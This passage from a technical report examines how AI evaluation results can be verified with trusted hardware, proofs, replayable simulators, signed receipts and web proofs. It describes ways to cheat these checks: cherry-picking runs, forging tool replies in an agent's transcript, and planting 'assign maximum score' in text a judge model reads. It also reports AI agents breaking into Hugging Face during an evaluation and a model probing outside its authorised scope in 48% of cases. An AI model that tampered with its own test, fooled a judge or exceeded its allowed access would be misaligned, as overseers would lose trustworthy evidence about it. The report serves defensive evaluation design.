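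Neither method can count runs outside the registered machines. Auditors inside the company have a better chance of finding those runs, because they can read its experiment records and question its staff.

### ManaTEE's claim about cherry-picking

Sun and Choi present ManaTEE, TikTok's system for testing hidden models in a TEE, as a way to be confident that results were not "faked, modified, or cherry-picked". They describe no limit on the number of runs and no public list of them.

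A developer could apply the method to the 80% model 20 times and obtain 20 genuine attestations. On average, the best of the 20 scores would be about 85%. If the developer sent its partner only the attestation for that run, every check would pass. The nonce would show at most that the run was recent, and it might not show even that, because Sun and Choi also say that the attestation report's eat_nonce field holds a hash of the model, which would be the same in all 20 runs.

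The claim is fair for choices within a run, because the parties agree on the script beforehand and the developer cannot drop failed questions or change the scoring rule after seeing the answers. To rule out cherry-picking between runs, the partner could issue a single-use number for each run, require a result for every number issued, and have the script take its seeds from a randomness beacon. The partner would also have to supply questions the developer had not seen, which is difficult because ManaTEE uses public benchmarks.

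### Exploratory runs

Developers have good reasons to run tests they do not publish, such as comparing many versions during training, looking for bugs in the harness and trying new prompts. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but recommend limiting each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time and publishing all the scores, with no option to retract them.

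That rule could backfire if applied to safety tests. A developer that had to publish every alarming result from an unfinished model might test less often, or wait until the model was nearly ready for release, when problems are harder to fix. Registration also takes time, and an engineer who has to file a plan before trying an idea may not try it.

The usual reply is to label each run as exploratory or confirmatory. Exploratory runs need no registration and support no public claim. A confirmatory run follows a registered plan and produces the score that the developer may advertise or show to a regulator. Thomas and colleagues, for example, run pilot tests on existing models and one confirmatory test on the next model, and report further tests as exploratory. A developer could explore with one set of prompts as often as it liked if the evaluator kept a second set for the confirmatory run.

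The labels work less well for tests of dangerous abilities, where the developer benefits from a low score and would like to hide runs in which the model succeeded. If a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a single registered attempt will miss this ability 95% of the time, while 20 exploratory attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one success. A regulator would lose the most useful evidence by ignoring exploratory runs, so it could require developers to report any success on such a task, whether or not they had registered the run.

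## Evaluations of agents whose tools and surroundings lie outside the proof

A developer that registers and publishes every run can still cheat by faking part of a run. This is difficult in a refusal test, where the evaluator fixes all 500 prompts beforehand. It is easier with an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. An agent gets most of its input during the test, from websites, databases, other models and people. A proof of inference can show that the agent's answers follow from those inputs, but not that the inputs were real.

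At step j, the model reads the history so far, hⱼ, and takes an action aⱼ. The environment, meaning everything the agent acts on, returns a reply oⱼ, and the harness adds both to the history:

aⱼ = F(W, hⱼ, sⱼ)
oⱼ = E(zⱼ, aⱼ)
hⱼ₊₁ = hⱼ ‖ aⱼ ‖ oⱼ

Here sⱼ is the seed, E is the environment and zⱼ is its current state, such as the contents of its files. A proof of inference covers the first line, and a verifier can check the third by comparing the recorded histories, but the second needs other evidence. Song explicitly says the design does not try to establish that outside tools' output is true. The provider also feeds tool replies into Song's proof as hidden inputs, so someone who checks the proof may never see them.

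*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a model plus a set of tools, each with its own method of proof. It shows that a record assembled from sound proofs is sound, but only against attackers that all of those methods can resist, so one tool without a proof leaves the whole record open to forgery.

### A forged reply in a three-step task

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent will use a password that nobody gave it. The agent's task is to summarise last month's sales. In step 1, the agent asks the company's database for the sales report and gets the reply "access denied". In step 2, it searches the shared files and finds a note containing the administrator's password. In step 3, it either logs in with the password, which counts as a failure, or stops and asks for permission.

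The model logs in with the password in 30 of 100 untampered runs, and the regulator allows at most 5. The developer controls the harness, so it can replace "access denied" with an invented sales report. The agent then summarises the invented figures and finishes without searching the shared files. If the developer does this in 25 of the 30 runs that would have failed, it can report 5 failures and pass.

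Every proof of inference in the forged runs still verifies, because the committed weights produced both the request and the summary. A checker who re-ran the model on the recorded inputs would get the same outputs, since the invented report is one of those inputs. A TEE that contained only the model would sign these runs too.

In a test of dangerous abilities, an invented "connection timed out" at the right moment could be enough to make the agent fail.

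### Why the claim must include the harness

Even when every tool reply is genuine, the harness affects how much of it the model can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that an agent must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model under two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations.

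| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, and the full range is 17.5% to 99.9%. The hash of the weights, H(W), would presumably be the same for all twelve results, so a reader who knew only the hash and the score could badly misjudge the model. A developer that wanted to make a dangerous ability look weak could choose the less effective harness and publish a genuine proof.

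Reporting scores without the harness has already caused confusion. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier model had used the Standard harness, under which Astra scored 62.7%. Binding both scores to H(C) would have shown that they came from different set-ups.

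OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness to use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing with these settings because its products use them. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparing companies and now publishes both scores. For a safety test, OpenAI's argument seems stronger, since a regulator needs to know what the model can do when people use it.

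The provider's own harness is harder to bind. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so the transcript it sees does not contain the model's full input. Song's design encrypts such hidden state, carries it from one reply to the next, and ties each proof to it. The design's first version does not cover compaction by another model, which would need its own commitment. That model's summary could omit an instruction, such as a user's warning not to use other people's passwords.

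### Putting the environment inside the TEE

The developer cannot easily invent the database's reply if the database runs in the same TEE as the model and the harness. The evaluator would supply the database and the shared files as software, and the attestation would include their hashes. This works well for tasks such as repairing a program, where everything the agent needs can be copied.

A search engine or a bank's live system will not fit in the TEE. If the agent has to contact one, its messages pass through a network that the machine's owner controls. The program inside the TEE can encrypt the connection and accept only the real service's certificate, which prevents the owner from altering the reply in transit. Readers of the score must still trust the service, and the hardware attacks described earlier still apply to the TEE.

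Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system of this kind for agents already in use, which they describe in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or tool calls and can block them. The developer wants to keep its agent private but prove to users that a particular public guardrail checked each response.

The TEE first loads and measures an open-source program that contains the guardrail. It then loads the developer's agent as secret data, and all the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through the measured program. For each response, the chip signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the response.

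Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation or the response itself, the check failed every time. Generating responses and running the guardrails took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. Creating an attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent, mainly because the enclave has to hold all its software in memory.

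All the language models in the experiment ran outside the TEE. The agent used GPT-5.1 and one of the guardrails used Llama Guard 3, both through outside services. The attestation therefore shows which service the program was written to call, but not which weights produced the responses. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust those services.

They also warn that the system does not prove an agent is safe. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. Since the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can study it, find wording that gets past it and build that into the agent. The proof would still be valid, because the guardrail did run. An agent that could execute commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail altogether, so they suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code.

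### Replaying a simulator

If the environment is a deterministic simulator, a checker can find forged replies without trusting the machine that ran the test. The developer commits to the simulator and its starting state. After the test, the checker starts a fresh copy, feeds it the recorded actions in order and compares the copy's replies with those in the transcript. In the sales task, the fresh copy would return "access denied" where the transcript contains a report.

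The checker doesn't need the weights and usually doesn't need a GPU. If 25 of 100 runs contain a forgery, replaying 10 of them at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and replaying all 100 would often take little compute. Someone still has to verify the model's side of the transcript, by a proof or another method. That is harder for agents because their transcripts are often too long for current proof systems.

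Existing work on agents provides some of the necessary parts. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which generates training data for agents that use tools, defines environments that can return to a saved state. Its records contain the task, the starting state, every action and reply, the final state and evidence of the outcome. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes an audit that separates replaying the saved record from running the task again, and introduces the scoring key only after the run.

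The simulator must give the same replies to the same sequence of actions every time. Clocks, random numbers and programs running in parallel can change a reply even if no one cheats, so the evaluator has to fix the time, the seeds and the order of events. A live price feed is unsuitable because its answer changes from minute to minute. If another language model plays a customer, its answers need their own commitment and proof. ARC-AGI-3 suits replay because its games are deterministic, but ARC Prize notes that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

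A simulator that can return to a saved state also lets the developer retry a single step. The developer could repeat step 3 until the agent asked for permission, and the replay would still match the final transcript. Fixing the seeds beforehand prevents this, as it does with repeated runs.

### Signed replies and receipts

An evaluator can also run the environment on its own server and sign every reply. For step j of run i, it would send the reply oⱼ with the signature

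σⱼ = Sign(i ‖ j ‖ H(hⱼ ‖ aⱼ) ‖ oⱼ)

The hash ties the reply to the history and to the agent's latest action. Without it, the developer could send the server a harmless request and insert the signed reply after a dangerous action. The run number prevents the developer from reusing a reply from another run.

The evaluator must stay online throughout the test, and any delay slows the agent. The developer must also trust the evaluator not to invent replies that make the model look bad. If both sides have committed to the same simulator, either can replay it to settle a dispute. A person who plays a customer can sign what they typed, but nobody can check by replay that the person would have given a different agent the same answer.

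If the evaluator does not run a service that the agent uses, the service itself would have to sign a record of the exchange. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which any service that an agent contacts issues a receipt. The receipt contains the time, whether the request succeeded, and hashes of the request and response. The service signs the receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner's encryption key is in the signed token that the agent presents to get access, so the developer cannot substitute another key.

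In an evaluation, the evaluator could act as the owner. An invented reply would then lack a receipt, because the service would never have received the request. Receipts could also reveal that the developer had removed a harmful action by the agent from the transcript.

The value of a signed tool record depends on who holds the signing key. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) describes a wrapper that signs a receipt for every outside call the agent makes. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs each tool result with a key the model cannot access. This reveals when a model reports an inbox search that it did not run. But a developer who runs that software can sign false results, as Figuera points out.

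Sello has gaps too. A service could collude with the developer, and an agent that avoids services using the protocol leaves no receipts. Figuera also acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. An evaluator could require them from sites built for a test, but probably not from a real bank.

### Proving where web data came from

A developer cannot prove what a website sent by publishing the session encrypted with TLS, the encryption most websites use. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that after the connection is set up, the website and the visitor use the same secret key to authenticate data. The visitor can therefore forge a page and authenticate it with that key, and nobody else can tell that the website never sent it.

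TLSNotary, an open-source protocol from the Ethereum Foundation, adds a witness to the session. The visitor and the witness each hold part of the key and must work together to complete the connection, so the visitor cannot forge a page alone. The witness does not see the page's contents, but at the end it signs a commitment to what the visitor and the website exchanged. The visitor can later reveal selected parts of the exchange and prove that they match the commitment.

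*Binding Agent ID* (2025) combines a proof about a TLS session with a proof that the agent's program used the data from it. The checks it lists cover the website's certificate and the authentication code on the data. By TLSNotary's argument, a developer that held the whole session key could pass those checks with forged data, so the scheme also needs a witness. The witness has to be present during the session because no later calculation can replace it.

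An evaluator can serve as its own witness, and then it doesn't have to trust anyone else. Everyone who was not in the session has to trust that the witness did not help the developer fabricate the session. A witness that acts for others is called a notary. Readers can demand signatures from several independent notaries, so that the developer would have to corrupt more than one.

The protocol uses a lot of data. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives these expected upload figures for an upgrade planned for 2025: about 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for every kilobyte sent and 40 kilobytes for every kilobyte received. A 1-kilobyte request with a 100-kilobyte reply would take

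25 + 10 + 4 = 39 MB

and an agent that opened 500 such pages would upload nearly 20 gigabytes. Sending is the expensive part, so the method is worst for calls to a language model, which usually include the whole conversation so far. In TLSNotary's cheaper proxy mode, the witness relays the encrypted traffic instead of sharing the key. TLSNotary notes that this relies on an extra assumption about the security of the network route.

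Grigor and colleagues compared TLSNotary with a TEE proxy, a relay in trusted hardware that reads the traffic and signs it. The idea goes back to Town Crier, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes as fetching web data inside a TEE and attesting to the result. Grigor and colleagues sent 500-byte messages to several commercial models and received replies of about 1 kilobyte. The table gives the average time per message in seconds.

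| Model | Direct | TEE proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

By the 32nd message, the notary added four to just over five seconds for each of these models, because the delay depends on the conversation's length, not the model's size. An evaluation could tolerate that delay, but the limit on length is a bigger problem. The researchers' own notaries accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English. The TEE proxy was much faster, but it handles passwords and prompts unencrypted, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it mainly for public data.

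Some agents reach their tools through a routing service. *TrustedARI* (2026) argues that existing notary designs would then either let the router read the messages or require proofs of whole requests and replies, with prohibitive overhead.

A valid web proof shows that a certain site sent certain data, but the data may be false. A developer could register a domain, put an invented sales report on it and obtain a valid proof. The evaluation plan therefore has to list the permitted sites. Grigor and colleagues' system also does not prevent someone from presenting an old proof. A developer could load a changing page repeatedly and keep the most convenient version unless the plan fixed the time and number of requests.

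Web proofs of calls to a model can show that the model's answers came from the developer's server and that the evaluator did not invent them, but they do not show which weights the server used.

### Judge models

Agents' work is often too varied for a simple scoring program, so many evaluators ask a second language model, the judge, to read the transcript and decide whether the agent passed. An evaluator who uses an open model as the judge can run it in a TEE and bind the score to the judge's weights, its instructions and the exact transcript. If the judge is a closed model on another company's server, a web proof can identify the server, but the company could change the model running on it.

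Bicakci designed this kind of record for grant proposals and considers an attack that also applies to agents. The party being judged writes the text that the judge reads, and could include an instruction such as "assign maximum score". A tested model could write the same instruction in a file or a code comment. If the judge followed it, the attestation would correctly show that the approved judge read the real transcript and gave it full marks.

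Before the judge reads a document, Bicakci's system removes invisible characters and hidden text, flags phrases that look like instructions, and records what it changed. It also keeps hashes of the original and cleaned versions so an auditor can compare them. These steps reduce the risk, but Bicakci regards the problem as unsolved. Cleaning requires care with agents because hidden text may be evidence of misbehaviour.

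A judge can also base its decision on something that never happened. *Actions with Receipts* addresses this by linking each claim to an exact quotation, its position in the record and a hash. An evaluator could require the judge to support each decision this way and have a simple program confirm that the quotation appears in the record. A human reviewer would still have to decide whether the quotation justified the score.

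### Agents that interfere with their own test

An agent can also falsify a result, even when its developer is honest. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent that can do that might also be able to edit its transcript, read the scoring key or change its score before the chip signs it.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, attacked or probed outside the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. ARC Prize also saw no sign of Astra trying to escape when it could run its own code in a sandbox. These results are encouraging, but they come from particular tests. If an evaluator has to rely on a model's good behaviour to measure that behaviour, the evaluation partly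 assumes what it is meant to test.

The signing step needs the most protection. An agent that took over the virtual machine after start-up would leave the measurement unchanged, as untrusted evaluation code would, and could then have the chip sign a false result of 100 passes out of 100. The agent's tools therefore have to run in a separate virtual machine that cannot reach the attestation service or any signing key.

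The transcript also has to be out of the agent's reach. A program outside the agent's machine should add each action, as it arrives, to a log that nobody can rewrite. If the agent kept the log itself, it could use the password, delete that entry and leave a record that looks complete. The network should allow only the connections that the task requires, and separate runs should not be able to exchange messages.

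The scorer should start only after the agent has stopped, and it should work from a saved copy of the final state. Until then, the agent should not be able to read the hidden tests or the judge's instructions. One TEE could run the agent and sign a hash of the transcript and the saved copy. A second TEE could check that signature, load the hidden tests and sign the score. *Cove* presents building blocks meant for joining attested computations in this way.

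The saved copy can be dangerous too, because the agent may have left a file that attacks the program that opens it. Scoring a programming task also requires running code that the agent wrote. That code should run in another sandbox without access to the expected answers or the results file. The scorer should compare the code's output with the expected answers outside that sandbox, so that the agent's code never reports its own result.
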